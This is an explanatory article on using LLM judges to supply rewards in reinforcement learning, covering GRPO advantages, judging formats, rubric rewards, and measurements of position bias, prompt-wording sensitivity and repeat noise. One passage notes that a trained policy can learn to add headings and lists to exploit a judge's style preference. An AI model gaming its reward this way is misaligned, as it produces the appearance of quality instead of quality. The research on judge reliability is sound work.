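# Order-robust scoring and multi-sample aggregation for LLM judges that grade reinforcement learning

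## How an LLM judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually another language model's answers. Developers use these grades to compare finished models and, increasingly, as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model answers practice questions and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grades are not fully consistent. A judge may change which of two answers it prefers when their order in the prompt is swapped, and its score for an answer may change when someone rewords the prompt or runs the judge again. Order-robust scoring means removing the influence of order, chiefly by judging each pair in both orders. Multi-sample aggregation means running the judge several times on the same answers and combining the results. Both make judging more expensive, so it matters how much harm inconsistent grades do,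 which depends on how training turns grades into changes in the model.

### From a question to an update

The policy is the model being trained. In each training step, it writes several answers to each question in a batch. The answers differ because the policy draws every token (a word or part of a word) at random from its predicted probabilities. The judge gives each answer a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the better-rewarded answers to a question more likely and the worse-rewarded ones less likely. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an openly released language model, each step uses 128 prompts with 16 answers each, which makes 2,048 answers to grade before each update.

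Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, give the formal version. The state is the question plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and a reward for whole answers is zero at every token except the last. Training then maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\,[R(x, y)],$$

the average reward R over questions x and complete answers y. An answer of a thousand tokens earns one number, and that number has to serve for all thousand.

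For some tasks, a short program can compute R by comparing a numerical answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, distinguish these easy cases from mathematics that is hard to verify, such as a matrix or a piecewise function that can be written in many equivalent forms. A language model already checks these harder answers better than rules do. In 168 cases where OpenAI's model o3 and the rule-based checker math-verify disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, o3 agreed with the human labels 94% of the time.

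Open-ended tasks have no reference answer to match. According to *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), writing, roleplay and multi-step office work require judgements along several interacting dimensions that nobody can specify completely. Two good essays on one prompt may share no sentence, so the scoring guides in *Writer-R1* (2026), a method for training models to write, describe acceptable properties that texts with different arguments, structures and wording can all have. Advice and planning are similar, because a reply to a patient can be accurate and still omit the warning that mattered, and a plan's steps can work in several orders. People could grade such answers, but hardly at 2,048 per training step. Pan and colleagues describe feedback from AI models as a way to cut the cost of human annotation, but list position bias, the influence of an answer's place in the prompt, among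 its drawbacks.

The reward model, an older substitute for human graders, learns from human preferences to output a number without an explanation. Its training data fix its criteria, whereas a prompted judge takes its criteria from the prompt, so developers can use the same judge for both medicine and short stories. A prompted judge also usually gives reasons for its judgments. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a study of how to copy a judge's abilities, draws this contrast.

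### Rewards count only relative to the group

Li and colleagues, Aggarwal and colleagues and NVIDIA all train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The algorithm that they started from needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect on a question. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the sampled answers instead. The answers to one question form a group. With G answers and rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

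$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma_r^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2 .$$

The formula subtracts the group mean from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) uses this form, with G in the denominator of the variance, and adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero.

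Suppose a judge scores four answers 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7 and the squared deviations are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the standard deviation is the square root of one half, about 0.71. The table shows the resulting advantages and how two changes to the scores affect them.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 0.71 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 7, 8, 8, 9 (one point more for everyone) | 8 | 0.71 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
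| 6, 8, 7, 8 (one 7 raised by mistake) | 7.25 | 0.83 | −1.51, 0.90, −0.30, 0.90 |

A judge that scores every answer one point too high does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the extra point. A mistake about a single answer changes the advantages of all four, including the three that the judge scored correctly. It raises the misjudged answer's advantage from 0 to 0.90, and the best answer loses about a third of its advantage. The other answer that scored 7 falls from 0 to −0.30, so training now discourages it even though its score did not change.

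The update gives every token of an answer that answer's advantage. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. GRPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

less a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model. When A is positive, raising ρ increases the objective until ρ reaches 1 + ε, after which there is nothing more to gain; when A is negative, the same holds for lowering ρ down to 1 − ε. The clipping keeps any one batch of rewards from dragging the policy too far.

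If all four answers had scored 7, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question. So besides being right on average, a judge has to distinguish between answers that the same model wrote to the same question, which are often very similar.

### What goes into a judge call

A judge call is one run of the judge on one prompt, and is the natural unit for counting cost. The prompt starts from a template, which is fixed text with slots for whatever varies. Li and colleagues used a template that describes the judge as a "severe but fair" grader and defines each band of a scale from 0 to 1. For example, 0.55 to 0.70 is adequate but generic, and anything above 0.84 needs strong craft or insight. The template also instructs the judge to start from 0.55 and move up or down on concrete evidence. Another careful author would have worded these instructions differently.

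The judge's prompt template has slots for the question, the answer or answers, and often a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a template for comparing two answers, where A is the policy's answer and B is a high-quality reference answer. The judge's instructions are to identify the key requirements of the question, compare A and B on them, avoid position and length bias, and write a critique of A alone.

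The judge then produces text one token at a time, just as the policy does. Its sampling temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At 0 the judge always takes the most likely token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks less likely ones. Aggarwal and colleagues ran their judges at 0.6 when they checked them on held-out data, while Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, set the temperature to 0 when judges were picking among finished answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues write a verdict as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the question, the answer and the criterion, which is the right way to think of any judge above temperature 0. A single call gives one draw, which the training algorithm treats as the grade.

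Most judges write some reasoning along with a verdict, which may be a score, a winner, a tie, or a yes or no. Aggarwal and colleagues' method passes only the scores to the policy, but the reasoning can still affect those scores. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with judges that explained themselves before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Explaining afterwards gave the best average result in 12 of 16 settings, especially with a small judge. They suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it in its verdict. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the result is better evidence that the order of a judge's output matters than that one order is best.

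### One answer, two answers or the whole group

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer and scores it on a fixed scale, often 1 to 10, and the score is the reward. A group of 16 answers needs 16 judge calls. As the policy improves, its scores bunch together in a narrow part of the scale, a problem that Li and colleagues call saturation.

Pairwise judging puts two answers into one prompt and asks which is better. To turn winners into rewards, one can count the share of rivals that an answer beats. For a group of K answers,

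$$r_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. An answer that beats two of its three rivals gets 0.67. Li and colleagues consider this often more stable than absolute scoring when answers differ only subtly, but they note its sensitivity to order and its price. Four answers make six pairs, and 16 make 120. In their own writing runs, a training step took 1,037 seconds with OpenRS, a method built on pairwise comparison, against 511 seconds with pointwise scoring under a fixed rubric, though OpenRS also has to build new criteria from the comparisons.

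A pairwise judge can return scores too. NVIDIA's judge reads the conversation so far, the new request and two candidate answers, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, and then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better), which is used to break ties. For example, if both answers score 4 and the ranking is 3, meaning the first is slightly better, the scores become 4.5 and 3.5.

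Listwise judging hands over the whole set at once. The judge may give every answer a score, as Aggarwal and colleagues allow, or put the answers in order, in which case Li and colleagues convert rank to reward by

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}_i - 1}{K-1}.$$

Four answers then receive rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. These rewards always produce the same advantages, 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the best answer is brilliant and the rest are poor or all four are nearly interchangeable. A ranking therefore guarantees a training signal from every group, including groups from which the model can learn little. Li and colleagues identify other risks: the prompt grows long, and a verdict may depend on the order of the answers or on which other answers are in the list.

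A ranking can also come from pointwise scores or pairwise preferences. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) sorts the scores, or combines the preferences through a vote or a tournament.

### Rewards from weighted criteria

A rubric can do more than guide an overall score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions with a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. The judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

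$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}, \qquad c_j \in \{0, 1\}.$$

They weighted an essential criterion 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the credit by avoiding them. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the optional one gets 2.6 / 2.9, or 0.90, while an answer that misses only the essential one gets 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. Zhang and colleagues instead give undesirable behaviour a negative weight and count only the positive weights in the denominator.

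Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, so making one call per criterion for each answer takes between 112 and 320 calls per question. With a cheap judge, this is affordable at small scale. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on judge calls for a 50-step run, with groups of eight answers and an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt. Anyone can read which criteria an answer failed, but unlike unit test results, these rewards depend on a language model's judgments, which could have been different.

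Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. This takes a single call per answer and did better overall than the weighted sum. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it achieved a relative gain of up to 31% over training on 1-to-10 scores without a rubric. Zhang and colleagues tested a single call that returns a separate yes or no for every criterion. With a small judge in one science setting, the share of groups in which every answer got the same reward, and which therefore provided no training signal, rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. The changes were much smaller with a stronger judge.

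Yes-or-no criteria produce ties. Li and colleagues applied a checklist to answers from before and after 120 steps of training and found that the share of groups with identical scores rose from 19% to 53%. Grading each criterion from 0 to 10 reduced ties between answers in all eight settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, and the resulting policy scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons.

### Three changes that should not matter

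In all of these designs, factors other than answer quality can affect the verdict. According to *JudgeStealer*, a prompted judge may remain sensitive to response order, prompt wording and the randomness of decoding. If swapping the order of two answers changes the verdict on them, the judge has position bias. If rewording or rearranging the template changes the verdict without altering what the template asks, the judge has template sensitivity. Variation between repeated identical calls is repeat noise. Pointwise judging avoids position bias because its prompt holds only one answer, but it is still exposed to template sensitivity and repeat noise.

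## Position bias: when the order of two answers changes the verdict

A pairwise judge reads one answer before the other. To test whether the order matters, researchers run the judge on the same pair in both orders and compare the verdicts. Leaving ties aside, the judge may pick the same answer both times, the answer shown first both times, or the answer shown second both times. The last two cases show position bias. Researchers measure this bias in two ways, which can give opposite impressions of the same judge.

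### Conflict rate and slot preference

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, defined the conflict rate as the share of pairs whose verdict changes after a swap. If vᵢ is the answer that wins pair i in the original order and vᵢ′ the answer that wins after the swap, then over N pairs

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,v_i \neq v_i'\,].$$

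Position consistency is one minus the conflict rate. Neither number tells us which slot benefits. For that, let p₁ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot in both orders, and p₂ the share on which it picks the second slot in both orders. Without ties,

$$\text{conflict rate} = p_1 + p_2, \qquad \text{net slot preference} = p_1 - p_2 .$$

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) makes a similar distinction between position consistency and "preference fairness", which is how much a judge favours answers in certain positions.

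Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It picks the same answer both times on 70 pairs, the first answer shown both times on 15, and the second answer shown both times on 15. Its net slot preference is zero (15 − 15), but its conflict rate is 30%. If the 70 stable verdicts split evenly between the slots, each slot wins 50 of the 100 comparisons in each order. Counting only how often each slot wins would make this judge look unbiased, even though its verdict depends on the order for 30 pairs.

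Real judges come close to this. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six judges in both orders on pairs drawn from 200 student essays and pairs drawn from 200 school texts. For the school texts, the better text was the one students would find easier to understand. The table gives their results for two OpenAI models, with the net preference calculated from the other two columns.

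| Judge and material | Conflict rate | Share of conflicts won by the first slot | Net slot preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, school texts | 22% | 61% | 5 points to the first |
| GPT-5.4-mini, school texts | 20% | 97% | 19 points to the first |
| GPT-5.4-nano, essays | 21% | 21% | 12 points to the second |
| GPT-5.4-mini, essays | 27% | 3% | 25 points to the second |

On the school texts, both judges changed about the same number of verdicts when the order of the answers changed, but most of nano's changes cancelled out because they favored opposite slots. Each judge also preferred a different slot for each of the two kinds of text, so a correction fitted to one task, such as a fixed bonus for the second slot, would have made the judge's verdicts on the other task worse.

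The direction of the bias can even vary within one dataset. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) ran each pair up to 12 times in each order and counted a judge as consistent only if all the verdicts agreed. By this strict standard, one of their judges was consistent on 37% of the pairs in a preference dataset, leaned towards the first slot on 30%, and leaned towards the second on 33%. They warn that an average over the whole dataset would make such a judge look almost free of position bias, because the opposite leanings nearly cancel out. This cancellation doesn't help in training, because each verdict affects the reward for a particular answer to a particular question.

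The conflict rate includes some verdicts that would have changed even without a swap. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send the original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the conflict rate. If a swap changes 12 verdicts in 100 and a repetition changes 9, the excess is 3. The raw conflict rate measures how unreliable a single call is, and the excess measures how much of that unreliability comes from the order.

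### The measurements of 2023

An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported position bias in Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the judges tested favoured the first position.

Wang and colleagues measured position bias on 80 questions. The judges, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, scored two answers from 1 to 10 in one prompt. One answer always came from Vicuna-13B, an openly released chat model. The other came from either ChatGPT, whose answers were close in quality, or Alpaca-13B, a weaker model.

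| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna's win rate in the first slot | Vicuna's win rate in the second slot | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

The prompt for both judges included an instruction not to let the order affect their judgement. ChatGPT still gave Vicuna 2 wins out of 80 in the first slot and 66 in the second, so the order decided the overall winner. At least 64 of its 66 changed verdicts favoured the second slot. GPT-4 mostly favoured the first. When it compared Vicuna with Alpaca, four verdicts changed with the order, but the changes cancelled out and Vicuna won 74 times in each slot.

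A judge's conflict rate also depends on its prompt. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to name a winner or a tie instead of scoring both answers, its conflict rate on the close match fell from 82.5% to 50.0%, which is still very high.

### Why close pairs change most

GPT-4's conflict rate was nine times as high on the close match as on the uneven one. A simple model explains why. Let d be the difference in quality between answers X and Y as the judge perceives it, and let b be the advantage that the judge gives to the first slot. With X first, the judge compares d + b with zero. With Y first, it compares d − b with zero. The two verdicts agree only if

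$$|d| > |b| .$$

If appearing first adds half a point to an answer's score, swapping the order changes the winner when the two answers differ by 0.3 points but not when they differ by 2 points, even though the bias is the same in both cases.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they grouped their pairs by score difference. GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on order when the scores differed by a point or less and were fairly stable when they differed by three or more. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which introduced the *CALM* collection of bias tests, also reported more bias on pairs that were closer in quality. Brocai and Becker could measure closeness independently of the judge because teachers had already ranked the school texts. After a swap, GPT-5.4-mini changed 34% of its verdicts on the quarter of pairs closest in that ranking and 4% on the quarter furthest apart.

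Verdicts are also easier to reverse when the judge itself is uncertain. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text. Pooled across most of their bias tests, misleading cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. In a typical model, swapping the answers shifted the probability by more than 0.10 for about a fifth of pairs without changing the verdict. A conflict rate misses these shifts, but they still affect the policy when training uses the probability as the reward.

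In reinforcement learning, the answers in a group all come from one policy, so they usually differ less than answers from two different models. Published conflict rates mostly come from comparisons between different models or between texts by different writers, and may therefore be too low for a training run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used close pairs, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, to make inconsistency easier to detect. This is a stress test for model evaluation, but answers in a group from a well-trained policy may be about as close.

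Brocai and Becker object that changed verdicts on close pairs do little harm. Their argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength θ and sets the probability that text i beats text j to

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}} .$$

If two texts differ in strength by 0.2, the stronger one should win 55% of the time, so a loss is weak evidence against it. If they differ by 3, it should win 95% of the time, and a loss is a serious error. When the aim is to rank many texts, errors on close pairs largely average out over many comparisons. The most extreme judge, Gemma-3-4B, changed 78% of its verdicts on the school texts when the order was swapped, always in favour of the first slot, yet its ranking was about as close to the teachers' as GPT-5.4-nano's was. Across 12 combinations of judge and material, consistency on far-apart pairs had a correlation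 of 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. For close pairs the correlation was only 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small.

This is a good reason not to reject a judge over its overall conflict rate. But it only partly applies to training, because the rankings relied on far-apart pairs, and a group of 16 similar answers may contain none. GRPO's scaling can also turn tiny differences in such a group into large advantages.

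### How widely judges differ

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of position bias. The researchers tested 15 judges on 22 tasks from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. About 40 models supplied the answers, and the judges made more than 150,000 evaluations of pairs and longer lists. Besides position consistency and preference fairness, the researchers measured repetition stability, which is how often a judge repeats its verdict when nothing has changed. This let them rule out chance as the explanation for the order effects.

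One study found that position bias varied considerably between judges and between tasks, so a judge's published bias figure for one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. The quality gap between the answers strongly affected the bias, while the length of the question and answers had only a weak effect. Shortening the answers is therefore unlikely to help much.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges built specifically to supply rewards. It measures their accuracy on benchmarks where one answer in each pair is known to be better, with the answers in their original order, reversed in every pair, and ordered at random. The table shows results for the original and reversed orders on two instruction-following benchmarks.

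| Judge | PPE-IFEval, first order | PPE-IFEval, second order | InfoBench, first order | InfoBench, second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 62.3% | 74.2% |
| RM-R1-7B (from Qwen) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 81.8% | 69.9% |
| RM-R1-7B (from DeepSeek) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 78.3% | 68.4% |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 80.9% | 78.5% |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 86.1% | 87.9% |

On PPE-IFEval, changing only the order of the answers moved the accuracy of RRM-7B, a small judge that reasons before its verdict, from 29.6% to 75.8%. With the order randomized, it scored 51.0%, which is about chance. On the ordinary chat questions in another benchmark, RewardBench, it scored 77.7% in random order, and reversing the pairs changed its accuracy by only 8 points. This fits the model above if d is the difference that the judge can detect. A judge that doesn't account for word count, for example,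 may detect little difference between two answers that a person who checks the count would find far apart.

The conflict rate is at least as large as the difference in accuracy between the two orders, because a pair whose verdict survives the swap is either right in both orders or wrong in both. RRM-7B must therefore have had a conflict rate of at least 46% on PPE-IFEval. But a small difference in accuracy doesn't guarantee a low conflict rate. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first slot scores 50% in both orders, even though every verdict changes. The steady accuracy of Rubric-ARM, which Xu and colleagues trained with shuffled answers, is encouraging but does not prove that few of its verdicts changed.

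The InfoBench columns most closely resemble training. Xu and colleagues made these pairs by sampling two answers from the same model and checking which one broke a constraint. Swapping the order changed the scores of the first three judges in the table by 10 to 12 points. RRM-7B did better in the second order, while both versions of RM-R1-7B did better in the first.

### A study that found almost none

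Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, a separate study that shares its main title with that of Shi and colleagues, called position bias negligible in all five judges it tested: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. For each kind of bias, Soumik built pairs that deserve a tie and computed

$$b = P(\text{judge picks the target}) - P(\text{judge picks the other answer}),$$

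which runs from −1 to 1. For position bias, the two answers were identical and the target was the first slot. No judge scored above 0.04, which on 50 pairs amounts to two more verdicts for one slot than for the other.

Style mattered far more. Soumik showed the judges the same content once in markdown, with headings, lists and bold type, and once as plain prose. After averaging over both orders, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. To check whether markdown was easier to read, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two readers are too few to settle what people prefer, but the gap is large. Length preferences across the judges ranged from 0.12 in favour of the shorter answer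 to 0.44 in favour of the longer one.

Style bias is also a problem for training because a policy can learn to write headings and lists, whereas it cannot choose the slot in which its answer appears. Judging in both orders does not remove this bias, because the judge favors the same style in either slot.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the metric. Soumik's score is a net preference, so opposite leanings cancel out, and the test uses identical answers, which a judge can recognise as copies and call a tie. Different answers of similar quality are harder to judge consistently, as Soumik's results on 400 MT-Bench pairs show. One strategy showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted a disagreement as a tie. Ties rose from 14 to 83 for GPT-4o, from 14 to 67 for Llama, from 12 to 54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 17 to 51 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 98 to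 131 for Claude Sonnet 4. The added ties are pairs on which the judge had picked a winner but did not confirm it after the swap. They imply conflict rates of at least 8% for Claude and 17% for GPT-4o, though some of the conflict is repeat noise. Soumik distinguishes this conflict rate from net preference and calls it "position sensitivity".

Lukassen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, and found that swapping the answers changed 21 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the comparison did. The two studies use different measures, so GPT-4o's score of at most 0.04 on one is consistent with its conflict rate of roughly a fifth on the other.

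The choice of judge accounts for another large part. Lukassen and colleagues gave the same 439 pairs to seven LLM judges. The excess was 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for each of the five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On pairs like these, recent general-purpose models have little position bias left, but they still have repeat noise. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again, so its raw conflict rate could still be as high as about 15%.

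Specialised judges may still have position bias. All eight typed decision models in the same study showed it, with an excess of up to 24 in 100. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which showed little position bias when it judged in the ordinary way. Lukassen and colleagues could not determine whether the bias returned because of the extra training, the missing explanation or the way the verdict was read out. A general model with little position bias therefore needs to be tested again after it is fine-tuned into a fast reward judge.

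Recent general models can also show position bias on some tasks. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested models on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same slot in both orders on 795 pairs, and it picked the second slot on 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an estimated slot preference close to zero, which *BayesJudge* describes as negligible dependence on position, but it still picked the same slot in both orders on 106 pairs, choosing the first on 38 and the second on 68.

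How close the two answers are in quality explains much of the remaining variation. With the judge and metric held fixed, the conflict rate was higher for closer pairs, rising from 5.0% to 46.3% for GPT-4 in 2023 results and from 4% to 34% for GPT-5.4-mini in 2026 results. The low figures for the newest models come from preference datasets with one preferred and one rejected answer per question. The conflict rate could be considerably higher for the near-equal answers of a single policy.

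A developer can measure position bias by sampling pairs of answers from the policy being trained and judging each pair in both orders. Judging each pair again in the original order shows how often the verdict changes from noise alone. For 500 pairs, this takes 1,500 judge calls, fewer than the 2,048 answers that NVIDIA grades in a single training step.

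## Changes from the prompt template and from plain repetition

Even when the order of the answers stays fixed, a verdict can change when a developer reruns the same call (repeat noise) or rewords the prompt (template sensitivity). *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, 2026), a benchmark for judges that check several requirements at once, draws a similar distinction.

### Wording measured against repetition

Suppose a judge has to pass or fail an answer. It passes the answer 90% of the time with wording A and 60% of the time with wording B. One call with each wording gives different verdicts 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. But two calls with wording A differ 18% of the time, and two calls with wording B differ 48% of the time. On average, 33% of verdicts would change without any rewording, and the wording accounts for the remaining 9 percentage points.

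In general, let pₖ be the probability of verdict k under wording A and qₖ its probability under wording B. Agreement across the wordings minus average agreement on repetition is

$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 .$$

The result is zero only if both wordings produce the same distribution of verdicts. Because the differences are squared, moderate shifts have little effect on it. Here, a 30-point drop in the pass rate lowers agreement by only 9 points. So if a study reports only the 42%, readers can't tell whether its judge is sensitive to wording or just noisy.

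### Twenty-five judges and two wordings

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this difference for 25 judges on 880 items from four collections with human labels. The judges marked 250 statements as correct or incorrect, rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5, chose the more relevant passage in 250 pairs, and chose the better chat answer in 130 pairs. Each judge received each item under two wordings and then both prompts again unchanged. For example, one wording asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another asks whether it is "accurate", and both request a yes or no.

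| Task | Possible verdicts | Average loss of agreement from rewording | Clearly above 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 0.045 | No |
| Relevance | A or B | 0.034 | No |

A loss of 0.181 means that rewording changed about 18 more verdicts per 100 than repetition did. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated losses under 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so in the last column seven judges from one company count for less than seven unrelated ones.

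Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, which gives a verdict more values to move between. When the researchers merged 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. Most disagreements were by a single point. Differences that small are less of a concern for a leaderboard, but in training a one-point mistake about one answer still changes every advantage in its group. The small loss on two-way verdicts also doesn't prove that those judgments are steadier, because a two-way verdict doesn't record a judge's move from a confident yes to a hesitant one.

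Noisy judges can look insensitive to wording. The table shows four judges on the coherence task.

| Judge | Agreement on repetition | Agreement across wordings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | 0.332 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.902 | 0.840 | 0.062 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.670 | 0.616 | 0.054 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash gives the same rating under two wordings less often than any of the other three judges. It looks steadiest in the last column because its ratings already change on a third of the summaries when the same prompt is repeated, so it has little agreement left to lose when the wording changes. Comparing all three columns shows that Gemini 3.7 Flash is the better choice here. Because low agreement on repetition can mislead in this way, Bellibatlu and colleagues left out of their averages the 11 of 98 combinations of judge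 and task in which it was below 0.90.

The software used to run a judge can also affect its reliability. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 a second time through an agent harness, a program that passes work to the model. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, the judge's agreement across repetitions fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and its agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The measured loss from rewording, which is the difference between the two, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though both kinds of agreement had worsened. A developer who tests a judge through one interface and trains with it through another may therefore get reliability figures that don't apply to training.

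Using a larger model does not reliably help. Within the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model lost slightly more than the 14-billion-parameter model on factuality, clearly more on relevance, and less on preference. Lee found that asking judges to reason made them correct more often but did not make them more stable in every case, and that the more accurate judges were not always more consistent.

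All of this assumes that the two wordings are equivalent. An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, since withdrawn, violated this assumption by including a template that asked whether a text contained errors, so that "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other templates. A judge that answered both correctly counted as inconsistent. The new templates all use the same labels with the same meanings, but nobody independent has checked that the 40 pairs of wordings are equivalent. The study also includes no judges from OpenAI.

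A judge can also be stable because it is ignoring its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how judges respond to rubrics, reversed the meaning of the criterion for 1,000 medical conversations and left the answers unchanged. A judge that follows its criterion should reverse its verdict every time. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama. Such a judge could do well on a test of rewording because it ignores the criterion, so a developer who selects for consistency also needs to test accuracy.

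### Five versions of one judge prompt

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared five wordings of each judge prompt. They took published prompts for tasks such as rating dialogue and checking answers against evidence, and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. After people reviewed the paraphrases, three annotators per pair rated how far two prompts asked for the same evaluation. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which is good, but some prompts may still have differed in meaning. Five language models served as judges on 12 datasets, at a temperature just above zero.

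The study measures agreement mainly with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Identical verdicts give 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Five runs of the same prompt reached 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average in the table of results is 0.40, although the text of the paper gives 0.24. Either figure is a large drop. Ten human annotators who worked from the same sets of paraphrased instructions reached 0.80.

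Agreement was highest, at 0.69, for judging whether an answer followed from supplied evidence. It was 0.28 for scoring open-ended answers from 1 to 10 and 0.26 for a yes-or-no verdict on the overall quality of a dialogue. Reinforcement learning needs LLM judges most for tasks like the last two.

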